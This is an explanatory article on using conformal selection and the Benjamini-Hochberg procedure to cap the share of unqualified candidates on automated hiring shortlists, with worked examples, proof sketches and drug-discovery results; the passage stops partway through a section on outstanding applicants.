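# Automated screening of job applicants with a statistical cap on unqualified candidates

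## How automated screening works and what a guarantee would add

Automated applicant screening uses software to reduce a large pool of job applicants to a shortlist for interviews or human review. Most screening systems give each applicant a score, which is meant to be higher for applicants who are more likely to be qualified, and drop everyone below a cut-off. A cut-off alone does not guarantee what share of the shortlist is qualified. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), by the Stanford statisticians Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, proposed a method called conformal selection, which picks the shortlist so that the share of unqualified people on it stays, on average, below a level the employer sets. The method works with any score because it only compares the scores of new applicants with those of past applicants whose outcomes the employer already knows.

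### From application to shortlist

A graduate applying for a trainee post at a large British company might first have to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. Recruiters call these "kill questions" because a wrong answer ends the application. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, came across them when it asked employers about their hiring software, according to its *Key findings*.

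Her CV then goes through a parser, a program that splits the document into fields such as degrees, past employers, dates and skills. There are two common ways to score it. A developer can train a model on past applications with known results, so that it learns which features went with success. Or the employer can give a language model the CV and the job description and ask for a rating, which requires no past results. The ICO found that employers also score game-based tests, psychometric assessments, written answers and interview transcripts. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the same findings, some tools predict whether a candidate will succeed in the recruiter's own selection process, which is different from succeeding in the job.

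The employer then applies the cut-off to the graduate's score. The ICO explains in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that high scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while applicants below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter reads their application.

Employers and the ICO disagree about how much recruiters contribute to screening decisions. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, and most of those it spoke to thought it unlikely that their software made decisions on its own. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions about candidates, which carry extra legal duties. It had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, so the proportion can't be generalized to all employers. Recruiters' involvement was weakest in rejections, because employers had bought the tools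 to save time, and reading the applications of people the software had ranked low would use up that time.

Employers are tempted to automate screening because they receive so many applications. One company in the ICO's findings receives around 10,000 a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. According to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025), 155 large British employers hired over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, or roughly 58 applications for each person hired.

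### How many employers use such tools

Surveys mostly ask about AI in human resources (HR) or in recruiting as a whole, which both cover more than screening. In the United States, SHRM, the professional association for HR staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. About 27% reported AI in recruiting, and 39% reported it somewhere in HR. Among the largest organisations, 60% had AI in their HR departments, compared with 33% of small ones. Résumé parsing was among the common uses, and in a later summary of the research, SHRM (2026) added résumé screening and matching candidates to jobs.

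German data give a better idea of how much of "AI in recruiting" is screening. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute, and the staffing company Randstad surveyed 538 HR managers in the third quarter of 2025. Among firms that used AI in recruiting, 70% used it to write job advertisements, but only 33% used it to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to make a preliminary selection (Randstad, 2025). If the 31% figure held in the United States, about 8% of organisations there would use AI to make a preliminary selection. This estimate is rough, and the prominence of résumé screening in SHRM's list suggests that the American figure is higher.

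Other surveys scatter widely:

- In Germany, the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, found AI for HR in regular use at 18% of establishments in 2025 and in pilot projects at another 7%, according to its *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*.
- In the UK, over half of the employers in the Institute of Student Employers' *5 trends you need to know from ISE’s recruitment survey 2025* fully automated some part of their testing. Few relied on AI alone at any stage, and the highest figure was 15%, for game-based assessments. Ulster University, which also surveyed graduate employers, found that just 4% had brought AI into recruitment.
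- In Singapore, nearly half of the employers that use AI in HR use it for recruitment, as Salim (2026), in *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so for recruitment*, reported from a survey by the national employers' federation.

Official statistics on AI use give an upper limit on the share of firms that screen applicants with AI. Eurostat data on the EU portal data.europa.eu show that 20.0% of enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025. For Singapore, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) gives 28.5%, which includes the 7.4% of firms that were only planning to use AI. Among Singaporean firms with more than 500 employees, the figure was 76.4%.

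Part of the spread in the survey figures comes from what counts as "AI". An automatically marked multiple-choice test with a pass mark involves no AI, but it has a score and a cut-off, so everything below applies to it. The surveys also count employers rather than applicants, and big employers receive far more applications each. The share of applicants who are screened automatically is therefore probably well above the share of employers who use automated screening.

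### A pool of 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. "Qualified" means that the person would reach an outcome the employer chose in advance, such as a satisfactory review after one year. The base rate, the share of all applicants who are qualified, is 10%.

An employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified. Its screen passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore shortlists 90 qualified and 90 unqualified people, so half of the shortlist is unqualified.

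Statisticians have a name for each side of this result. Power is the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, here 90%. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of unqualified people on one actual shortlist:

FDP = (unqualified people on the shortlist) ÷ (all people on the shortlist)

Here it is 90 ÷ 180, or 0.5. An empty shortlist has an FDP of zero by convention.

By the usual measure of accuracy this screen looks good. It is right about the 90 qualified people it passed and the 810 unqualified people it rejected, 900 out of 1,000, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. A screen that rejected every applicant would be 90% accurate too. The trouble is that unqualified people outnumber qualified ones nine to one, so a small error rate among them yields as many names as a high success rate among the qualified. If the base rate changes and the screen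 does not, the FDP moves a long way:

| Qualified people among 1,000 applicants | Qualified people on the shortlist | Unqualified people on the shortlist | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |

To lower the FDP to 10% in the original pool while still finding 90 qualified people, the screen could let through only 10 of the 900 unqualified applicants, or about 1%. It now lets through 10% of them.

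### Why an ordinary cut-off does not settle the matter

Employers commonly shortlist a fixed number of people, such as the top 50, or everyone above a fixed score, such as 0.8.

The top 50 applicants in this pool could all be qualified if the score ranks people perfectly, but if the score is no better than chance, about 45 of them will be unqualified, the same proportion as in the pool. Taking the top 50 can therefore produce either result. Even with a perfect ranking, if only 30 qualified people apply one year, the top 50 will include at least 20 unqualified people.

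A score of 0.8 can be read as a probability if 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 turn out to be qualified, 90% of those who score 0.9, and so on. A cut-off at 0.8 then keeps the unqualified share to 20% or less on average. But somebody has to check the scores against outcomes, and a language model's ratings don't match them by default. Scores that are accurate in one pool of applicants can also be wrong in another. Suppose a developer trained the model on data in which half the people were qualified, and 80% of those who scored 0.8 were qualified. The odds at that score were 4 to 1, from a starting point of 1 to 1. In a pool where one applicant in ten is qualified, the starting odds are 1 to 9. If qualified and unqualified people still score as they did before, the odds at a score of 0.8 become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

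More careful statements of confidence about each applicant would not necessarily avoid this problem, because a guarantee that holds across all applicants can fail among those shortlisted. Jin and Candès found this with data from drug discovery, where the task is similarly to find the few active compounds in a large library. Only 3% of the compounds in their data were active against HIV. They used a standard technique that gives each compound a set of possible answers ("active", or "active or inactive") and guarantees that the set contains the truth for at least 90% of compounds. The guarantee held, but when they selected the compounds whose set contained only "active", about 80% of them were inactive. Raising the confidence level to 99% still left more than 35% inactive. The guarantee covered all compounds together, but the errors were concentrated among the few that looked promising. Those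 few are the only ones a selector cares about, so a useful guarantee has to apply to the shortlist itself.

### What the guarantee adds

Nobody knows the FDP of a shortlist when the employer draws it up, because the applicants have not yet done the job. The FDP also varies by chance. Another 1,000 people from the same source might include 93 qualified applicants or 108, and some of the unqualified ones would happen to have impressive CVs. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over this random draw of applicants, past and new. Conformal selection caps this average, so the FDP of any single shortlist can still exceed the cap.

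An employer can choose the cut-off using calibration data, which are records of past applicants whose outcomes are known and whom the developer did not use to train the score. Suppose the employer has 1,000 such applicants, and 90 qualified and 90 unqualified people scored above 0.8. If it keeps that cut-off, it can expect about half of the next shortlist to be unqualified, so it has grounds to raise it. The calibration data must be separate from the training data because a model fits the cases it was trained on more closely than new ones, and testing it on those cases would overstate its accuracy. Conformal selection turns this comparison into an exact rule. The proof by Jin and Candès holds for a finite number of past applicants.

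Such full records are rare. In a later paper, *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), the same two statisticians point out that a college has graduation outcomes only for the students it admitted, and they see a similar problem in hiring.

That matters because the comparison depends on exchangeability. Past and new applicants, each with a score and an eventual outcome, are exchangeable if reordering them in a single list would leave all the joint probabilities unchanged. A person's score and outcome then give no clue to whether that person is from the old group or the new one. Independent draws from one stable pool meet this condition, and so does a random split. For example, an employer with 2,000 applications could choose 1,000 at random, evaluate those people thoroughly, and use them as calibration data for the other 1,000. The condition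 fails if, say, a new job board brings in applicants of whom 2% are qualified, compared with 10% before. The old record would still imply an FDP of 50%, but the real one would be 84% (see the table above).

Conformal selection lets an employer choose a target level q, such as 0.1, and guarantees a shortlist whose FDR is at most q, provided that past and new applicants are exchangeable. This guarantee depends on the score, the recorded outcome, a stable applicant pool and the calculation.

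The guarantee still holds when the score is poor, but a poor score can make it useless. If the score carried no information, any shortlist from the pool of 1,000 would be 90% unqualified on average, so the procedure could hold the FDR at 0.1 only by returning an empty shortlist in at least eight rounds out of nine. The recorded outcome determines what "qualified" means, so if the record shows who pleased their first manager, the cap applies to people who would not please theirs. Past applicants are a fair guide to new ones only if the pool is stable. The calculation also has conditions, some of which are easy to break by accident. For instance, Jin and Candès warn that an employer who sets the pass mark for "qualified" after looking at the calibration data may lose the guarantee.

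## How the shortlist is computed

### Why prediction sets mislead a selector

Conformal selection grew out of conformal prediction, which produced the sets of possible answers in the HIV example. Simple counting explains most of the 80% error rate among the compounds whose 90% set contained only "active".

The wider set, "active or inactive", can't be wrong, so every error was an inactive compound that got the narrow set. A 90% guarantee allows errors on 10% of all compounds, and Jin and Candès found an actual error rate very close to that. But only 3% of the compounds were active, so even if all of those had received the narrow set, the selection would have contained about 10 inactive compounds for every 3 active ones, or 77% errors. With 99% sets, the same calculation gives 1 inactive compound for every 3 active ones, or 25%. The actual figure was higher, over 35%, because the model missed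 some of the active compounds.

The same thing can happen in the pool of 1,000 applicants with 100 qualified people. A 90% guarantee permits 100 errors. If all 100 are unqualified applicants placed on the shortlist, they make up at least half of it. A higher confidence level reduces the errors, but the level an employer needs depends on the base rate and on the score.

One crude fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants and a target of 0.1, an applicant's prediction set would have to contain only "qualified" at 99.99% confidence. This caps the probability of shortlisting any unqualified applicant, and therefore the FDR, but it is far stricter than the employer asked for. No one can reach that confidence without at least 9,999 past applicants to outrank. When Jin and Candès tested the correction on 1,000 of the HIV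 compounds, it had much lower power than conformal selection, and in their simulations it found almost nothing.

### From a score to a p-value

Conformal selection does not fix a confidence level in advance. For each new applicant it tests the hypothesis "this applicant is unqualified", and it shortlists the applicants for whom the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. Hypotheses in statistics usually concern a fixed fact, such as the average effect of a drug. This one concerns a single person's future outcome, which is itself random. Jin and Candès write it as

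H_j: Y_j ≤ c_j

where Y_j is the outcome of applicant j and c_j is the pass mark. If the record only says yes or no, Y is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one.

To measure the evidence, the employer needs a function V(x, y) of an application x and an outcome y. Jin and Candès call V a nonconformity score, but it is not the same thing as the model's score, written s(x) here. V has to be monotone, which means that it never falls when the outcome y rises. They recommend a "clipped" version:

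V(x, y) = M·y − s(x)

M is a constant large enough that every qualified person has a higher V than every unqualified person. For scores between 0 and 1, M = 2 is usually enough. An unqualified person's V is −s(x), so the lowest values of V belong to unqualified people with high scores.

The employer then takes these steps:

1. Compute V for every past applicant in the calibration data, using the recorded outcome.
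2. Compute V for every new applicant as if that person were unqualified, since the real outcome is unknown.
3. Rank each new applicant's V among those of the past applicants, which gives the conformal p-value.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the p-values at the target level q.

With the clipped V, past applicants who turned out to be qualified never rank below a new applicant, so they drop out of the count in step 3. The p-value becomes

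p = (1 + number of unqualified past applicants who scored higher) ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of past applicants, including the qualified ones. The added 1 stands for the new applicant and keeps the p-value above zero. A small p-value means that hardly any unqualified person in the record scored so well.

The p-value is closely related to the prediction sets that failed above. It determines the highest confidence level at which an applicant's set contains only "qualified". For a p-value of 0.05, that level is 95%, and at higher levels the set also contains "unqualified". The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the p-values of the whole pool to set how high an applicant's level must be to make the shortlist.

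### Ten applicants, worked in full

Suppose an employer has calibration data on 19 past applicants. Ten were qualified. The other nine were unqualified and scored 0.81, 0.62, 0.55, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.10. Ten new people apply, and the employer sets q at 0.2.

The new applicant with a score of 0.77 ranks below one unqualified past applicant, who scored 0.81. Her p-value is therefore (1 + 1) ÷ (19 + 1), or 0.10. The top four new applicants scored higher than every unqualified past applicant, so each has a p-value of 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05.

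The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with a limit of q × k ÷ m, where m is the number of new applicants. Here the limit rises by 0.02 with each row:

| k | Score | Unqualified past applicants who scored higher | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
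| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | No |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | No |
| 8 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | No |
| 9 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | No |
| 10 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.20 | No |

The procedure finds the last row within the limit, which is row 6, and shortlists everyone down to that row, regardless of the "No" in the first two rows. The shortlist is the six applicants who scored 0.70 or more.

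The limit is easier to understand as an estimate of the FDP. At a cut-off of 0.70 the p-value is 0.10, so about 10% of all applicants, or one in ten, should be unqualified people who score at least that well. Six of the ten new applicants reach the cut-off, so the estimated FDP is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. At a cut-off of 0.60, seven applicants qualify for the shortlist and the expected number of unqualified people rises to 1.5, so the estimate is 21%, which is over the target. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure picks the longest shortlist whose estimated FDP is at most q.

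The same estimate works for the pool of 1,000 applicants in the previous section, with 1,000 past applicants and a target of 0.1. The number of unqualified past applicants above the cut-off, plus one, must be at most about a tenth of the number of new applicants above it. Above the old cut-off of 0.8, there were 90 unqualified past applicants and about 180 new applicants. This gives a total of 91, which is over the limit of about 18, so the cut-off has to go up.

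The ten-person example is very sensitive to q. At 0.3 the shortlist grows to nine people, and at 0.1 it is empty, even though four applicants outscored every unqualified person in the record. Only those four have a p-value of 0.05, the smallest possible with 19 past applicants, and at q = 0.1 the limit does not reach 0.05 until the fifth row. A non-empty shortlist must contain at least m ÷ (q × (n + 1)) people. An employer with 1,000 new applicants, a target of 0.1 and 99 past applicants must therefore shortlist either nobody or at least 100 people. With 999 past applicants, the minimum falls to 10. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, derived the same kind of minimum for a close variant of the method.

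An applicant's result also depends on who else applies. Suppose three people with scores of 0.30 had applied instead of the three who scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84. The applicant who scored 0.70 would still have a p-value of 0.10, but no row would be within its limit and the shortlist would be empty. Strong rivals can therefore help an applicant, unlike under a "top 50" rule, where they can only hurt, because a shortlist with more strong candidates has room for a few more doubtful ones.

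### Why the average stays below the target

The proof relies on what Jin and Candès call the oracle p-value, p\*, which nobody can compute because it depends on the new applicant's unknown real outcome. It ranks the new applicant by V, calculated with that outcome instead of the assumed "unqualified". If past and new applicants are exchangeable, the new applicant's real V is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 values. In the example, each of the 20 places has a probability of 5%, so p\* is at most 0.05 with probability 5%, at most 0.10 with probability 10%, and so on.

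An unqualified applicant never gets a p-value smaller than p\*. If the outcome is a yes or no, the assumption in step 2 is correct for that applicant, so the computed p-value equals p\*. If the outcome is a grade, an unqualified applicant's grade is at or below the pass mark. V rises with the outcome, so the V computed at the pass mark is at least as high as the V at the real grade, and the computed p-value is at least as high as p\*.

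For a qualified applicant, the computed p-value can instead be lower than the oracle p-value, which gives the method its power. If the applicant who scored 0.77 is qualified, her real V is higher than those of all nine unqualified past applicants, so her oracle p-value is at least 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, while her computed p-value is 0.10.

It follows that, for any level a between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ a and the applicant is unqualified) ≤ a

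This covers one applicant at a time. To cover the whole shortlist, Jin and Candès split the FDR into one term per applicant. Each term is the average of a quantity that equals 1 ÷ R when that applicant is both unqualified and shortlisted, and zero otherwise, where R is the length of the shortlist. They show that no term exceeds q ÷ m, where m is the number of applicants, so the FDR is at most q.

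Jin (2023), in *Selection by Prediction*, a talk on the method, bounds each term in two steps:

1. Replace the applicant's p-value with p\*. For an unqualified person this either changes nothing or lowers the p-value. Lowering the p-value of someone who is already on the shortlist does not change who else is on it, so R stays the same.
2. Bound the average of 1 ÷ R over the cases in which p\* is within the limit q × R ÷ m. If R were always 6 in the example, p\* would be within the limit of 0.12 with a probability of at most 12%, and 0.12 ÷ 6 is 0.02. If R were always 3, the limit would be 0.06, and 0.06 ÷ 3 is again 0.02. That is q ÷ m, and ten such terms add up to 0.2.

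However, R varies with everyone's p-values, which all come from the same calibration data. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) also points out this complication. If a small p\* tended to come with a short shortlist, where one unqualified person makes up a large share, the term could exceed q ÷ m.

A condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS) rules this out. Roughly, it requires that if one p-value is higher, the others are more likely to be high. Formally, the condition applies to every set D of lists of p-values such that raising entries in a list never takes it out of D. The probability that the applicants' p-values are in D, given that p\* equals x, must not decrease as x increases. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR under this condition.

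Conformal p-values meet this condition because they share their calibration data. If the 19 past applicants happened to include several unqualified people with very high scores, all ten new p-values would be higher. With no such people, they would be lower and the shortlist would be longer. So a small p\* tends to come with a long shortlist, and a single error makes up a smaller share of it.

### What a p-value of 0.05 does not mean

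In the ten-applicant example, 10% of unqualified applicants get a p-value of 0.05 or less. An unqualified newcomer is equally likely to rank anywhere among ten unqualified people, the nine past ones and the newcomer, and so has a one-in-ten chance of outscoring the other nine and getting a p-value of 0.05. This differs from a textbook test, where a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true.

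The guarantee for one applicant concerns the probability that the applicant gets a small p-value *and* is unqualified. If half of the pool is unqualified and 10% of unqualified applicants get a small p-value, this probability is 5%. The guarantee keeps P(p ≤ a and unqualified) at or below a, but P(p ≤ a given unqualified) can be larger than a.

The gap is easy to calculate with the clipped V. Let K be the number of unqualified past applicants. If the employer compared new applicants only with these K people, the p-value would have K + 1 in the denominator instead of n + 1, and it would behave like a textbook p-value. The clipped p-value equals this p-value multiplied by (K + 1) ÷ (n + 1), as Jin and Candès noted and Choi restates. In the example, the factor is 10 ÷ 20, so the clipped p-values are half as large as the textbook ones. If 90% of the pool is unqualified, the factor is about 0.9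 and the difference hardly matters.

Jin and Candès also give an example with the plain choice V = y − s(x) in which high scores go with poor outcomes. Half of the people are unqualified, and more than 9% of those get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The probability that a person is both unqualified and gets such a p-value is still below 5%.

The weaker statement is enough because only people who are both unqualified and shortlisted count towards the FDP. But because it is weaker, a recruiter shouldn't treat one applicant's p-value on its own as a verdict on that person. The p-value is also not the probability that the applicant is unqualified, which depends on how many qualified people get the same score.

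### The two theorems

Jin and Candès prove that the cap holds under two sets of conditions. In both, V must be monotone, and the developer must have trained the score without using the calibration data or the new applicants.

Suppose that past and new applicants, each with an application and an outcome, are drawn independently from the same population, and that the pass marks do not make them dependent on each other. Then for any q between 0 and 1, the shortlist has an FDR of at most q. The theorem holds for any population and any number of past and new applicants.

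**Exchangeable data.** The FDR is again at most q if two conditions hold. The first is that no two values of V are tied. The second is that the real V of each new applicant is exchangeable with those of the past applicants when the values of V that the employer computed for the other new applicants are held fixed.

The theorem for exchangeable data covers random splits, as when an employer evaluates a random 1,000 of 2,000 applications and screens the rest. The two groups are not independent draws, because a person picked for evaluation cannot be in the other group. Jin and Candès were thinking of drug libraries, where a laboratory tests a random sample of the compounds and predicts the results for the rest.

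The proof for exchangeable data doesn't assume PRDS. It fixes the n + 1 real values of V for the past applicants and applicant j, but not which value belongs to whom. All assignments are equally likely, so applicant j's rank is still random. The proof also slightly modifies the other new applicants' p-values so that they don't depend on the assignment, which leaves the shortlist unchanged in the relevant cases. The rank is therefore independent of the shortlist it is compared with, and each term is again at most q ÷ m.

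If the two groups come from different populations, neither theorem applies as stated. Jin and Candès later developed weighted p-values for some of those cases.

The theorems also use slightly different p-values. In the theorem for independent data, the employer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each new applicant and multiplies the added 1 in the formula by that number. This breaks ties and makes the p-values a little smaller, but it also makes some results depend on luck, which an employer would find hard to explain to a rejected applicant. In the ten-applicant example, the six people on the shortlist would stay on it, the applicant who scored 0.60 would have an 84% chance of joining them, and the one who scored 0.50 would have a 20% chance.

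The p-values in the table are computed without random numbers, so the same data always give the same shortlist. The theorem for exchangeable data covers them as long as there are no ties, but ties are common in hiring. If a language model rates every CV from 1 to 10, hundreds of applicants will share a score. Choi proves that, for independent data from one population, the clipped method without random numbers still caps the FDR when there are ties, if ties count against the applicant. This means that the formula counts the unqualified past applicants who scored *at least as high* as the applicant.

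### Why the score can be a black box

The proof holds however the score is computed, because the method uses only the order in which the score ranks people, and exchangeability ensures that a new applicant's place in that order is random. The score can be a neural network's output, a language model's rating or a mark out of 20 on a test. The proof also covers a score that ranks people at random, although such a score will rarely put anyone on the shortlist.

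The score must be the same function for everyone. If the vendor updates the model between two hiring rounds, the employer has to rescore the past applicants with the new version before comparing them with anyone. Choi compares several procedures for using the calibration data and warns that each guarantee applies to a procedure chosen in advance. An employer that runs several of them and keeps the shortlist it likes best loses the guarantee.

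Simulations by Jin and Candès show that a valid score isn't necessarily a useful one. They generated data in eight ways, trained three common types of model on each, and set q at 0.1. The FDR stayed below 0.1 in every configuration. In one of the eight settings, the three models had similar FDRs but drastically different power.

### Which score finds the most qualified people

If every score is valid, the employer should choose the one with the highest power. Jin and Candès work out what that is for very large numbers of past and new applicants. The problem is then to choose a group of applicants that

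- contains as many qualified people as possible, and
- has an unqualified share of at most q.

Write π(x) for the probability that a person with application x is qualified. Shortlisting this person adds π(x) to the expected number of qualified people. It also adds 1 − π(x) to the expected number of unqualified people, of which the cap allows q per name on the shortlist. So each person either saves or uses up some of the allowance:

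(1 − π(x)) − q

With q = 0.2, an applicant who is 90% likely to be qualified adds 0.1 to the allowance, and one who is 70% likely uses up 0.1. One applicant at 90% therefore makes room for one at 70%, and their average is 80%. An applicant at 50% uses up 0.3, so it takes three at 90% to make room for one. Applicants with lower probabilities use more of the allowance and contribute less to the shortlist, so the employer does best by selecting applicants in descending order of π(x) until the allowance runs out.

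This is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about which test finds the most true effects at a given error rate. It implies that the best score is an applicant's probability of being qualified, or any other number that ranks applicants in the same order. A developer should therefore train the model to estimate that probability. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank applicants correctly. If the model outputs 0.6 for everyone who is actually 80% likely to be qualified and 0.3 for everyone who is 50% likely, the shortlist is the same as with the correct figures.

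The choice of V also affects power, especially when the outcome is a grade. Suppose past employees have review grades from 1 to 5, the pass mark is 3, and the model predicts the grade. A simple choice is V = y − s(x), the actual grade minus the predicted one. A past employee with a predicted grade of 4.5 who got 3.2 passed, but her V is −1.3. A new applicant's actual grade is unknown, so the pass mark is used instead, and an applicant with a predicted grade of 4.0 has a V of 3 − 4.0 = −1.0. The past employee's V is lower, so she counts as evidence against the new applicant even though she was qualified. The clipped V prevents this by assigning a very high value to everyone who passed.

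The clipped V had the highest power in all the simulations by Jin and Candès. The proof bounds the FDR by counting everyone with a small oracle p-value, qualified or not. With the clipped V, qualified people have oracle p-values too large to be counted, so the actual FDR is close to the permitted level. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes clipped scores as a standard choice and shows that any monotone V can be clipped to increase power.

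### Comparing new applicants only with unqualified ones

It may seem odd that qualified past applicants count in the denominator of the p-value when they never count in the numerator. Jin and Candès also describe a variant, cfBH0, that leaves them out. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of unqualified past applicants who scored higher) ÷ (K + 1)

In the ten-applicant example, K + 1 is 10, so all the p-values double. The top four become 0.10 and the next two become 0.20. No row is now within its limit, so the shortlist is empty.

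In return, cfBH0 caps the FDR for any given combination of qualified and unqualified new applicants. This is a stronger guarantee than the clipped method's, which caps only the average over pools with different numbers of qualified people. Choi shows that cfBH0's cap therefore still holds if the share of qualified applicants changes, as long as the distribution of unqualified people's scores stays the same.

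The qualified past applicants help the employer estimate how common unqualified people are. With ten qualified people among 19, about half of the new applicants should be unqualified, so the expected number of unqualified high scorers is about half of what it would be if everyone were unqualified. The variant ignores this information and assumes the worst case, in which every new applicant is unqualified. Choi describes the clipped method as equivalent to cfBH0 with the target q multiplied by (n + 1) ÷ (K + 1), which in the example means running cfBH0 at 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the share of unqualified people in a large record is below q, the clipped method will almost certainly shortlist everyone. This is reasonable if the new pool is like the old one, because the pool as a whole then already meets the target.

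When nearly everyone is unqualified, the two methods give almost the same result. Jin and Candès ran both on the HIV data, using 60% of the 41,127 compounds to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and 20% as the new pool of about 8,000. They repeated this for 100 random splits and averaged the results:

| Target level q | Method | FDR | Power | Compounds selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
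| 0.1 | Clipped | 0.096 | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 0.1 | cfBH0 | 0.086 | 7.4% | 24.8 |
| 0.2 | Clipped | 0.196 | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | cfBH0 | 0.192 | 16.9% | 61.8 |
| 0.5 | Clipped | 0.495 | 41.0% | 240 |
| 0.5 | cfBH0 | 0.474 | 39.7% | 222 |

The FDR was below the target in every row, on the same data where the prediction sets had failed. Staying below the target meant a short list, and at q = 0.1 the clipped method found only about one in thirteen active compounds. The network was deliberately simple, and Jin and Candès expect a better one could find more.

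A lower target q required a higher cut-off. At q = 0.1, a compound needed a predicted score of around 0.8, while at q = 0.5 a score between 0.2 and 0.4 was usually enough.

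## What the guarantee covers in one hiring round, and whom it leaves out

The error rates in the HIV table are averages over 100 random splits of the data, but an employer interviews people from a single shortlist. The cap on the FDR also does not cover the qualified people whom the employer rejects.

### Why the employer's own average can exceed the cap

An empty shortlist has an FDP of zero, so rounds that return nobody pull the average down:

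FDR = P(the shortlist is not empty) × (average FDP of non-empty shortlists)

If the cap is 10% and half of all rounds return nobody, the other rounds can average 20% unqualified candidates. If four rounds in five return nobody, the remaining ones can average 50%. The employer only interviews people from non-empty shortlists, so it experiences this higher average rather than the average over all rounds. The two averages are close when the pool is large and the score is good, because empty shortlists are then rare.

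The average that the cap limits differs most from the overall share of unqualified people among those shortlisted when an employer treats every applicant as a separate round. With a single applicant, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure passes anyone whose p-value is at most q. In the pool of 1,000 with 100 qualified people and q at 0.1, about 100 unqualified people would pass, along with at most 100 qualified ones, so at least half of those who pass are unqualified. The cap is still met because nobody is shortlisted in at least 80% of the rounds, and each of those rounds counts as zero in the average. An employer should therefore run the procedure on the whole pool at once, and applicants who arrive one by one need a different method.

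Non-empty shortlists also vary by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 past and 1,000 new applicants, the cut-off lies just above the tenth-best unqualified past applicant, and about 100 new applicants reach it. The estimated FDP is then 10%. Now line up all the unqualified people, past and new, from the highest score down. The two groups are about the same size, so each place in the line is like a coin toss between "past" and "new". The number of unqualified people on the shortlist is the number of new applicants who stand ahead of the tenth past one. It averages 10, but it will be 15 or more in about 15% of rounds, and 20 or more in about 3%. (This treats the tenth place as fixed in advance, whereas the real procedure picks it from the data.)

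Some of this variation does not even out over the years, because an employer has only one record of past applicants. If that record contains unusually few unqualified people with high scores, the cut-off will be too low in every round that relies on it. In the example, about two thirds of employers would average between 7 and 13 unqualified people per shortlist over the long run.

### Bounds for the shortlist at hand

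Many employers would rather have a statement such as "with 90% confidence, at most 20% of this shortlist is unqualified". *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* provides one. Since an unqualified applicant's p-value is never below the oracle p-value, the number of unqualified people with p-values up to some threshold t is at most the number of oracle p-values up to t. The oracle p-values depend only on how past and new applicants rank when mixed together, so under exchangeability a computer can simulate them without any real applicants:

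1. Draw n + m random numbers and treat the first n as past applicants and the other m as new ones.
2. Compute the p-values of the "new" ones from their ranks, and record what share of them is at or below each threshold t.
3. Repeat this many times, and find a limit G(t) that the share stays within, at every t, in at least 90% of the simulations.
4. Take the real p-values, and divide m × G(t) by the number of new applicants whose p-value is at most t.

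With at least 90% probability, the result is an upper bound on the FDP at every threshold at once, so the employer can look at every possible shortlist before picking a cut-off.

The extra confidence makes the bound much higher than the average. In the coin-toss example, the 90% bound for one cut-off fixed in advance is 16 unqualified people, while the average is 10. A bound that holds for all cut-offs at once is higher still. How high it is at small p-values, where shortlists come from, depends on the shape of G(t). The simulated shares vary less near zero, so a limit with the same margin everywhere is looser there than it needs to be. The paper recommends a margin that narrows as p-values approach zero.

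The paper tested its 90% bound on 30,060 pairs of drugs and target proteins. In 92 of 100 runs, the true proportion of false discoveries stayed below the bound at every threshold. The bound applies only to shortlists that include every candidate with a p-value up to some cutoff, so it no longer applies if a recruiter picks names by hand from such a list.

### Outstanding applicants and lenient targets

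The minimum length of a non-empty shortlist, m ÷ (q × (n + 1)), can shut out an outstanding applicant.

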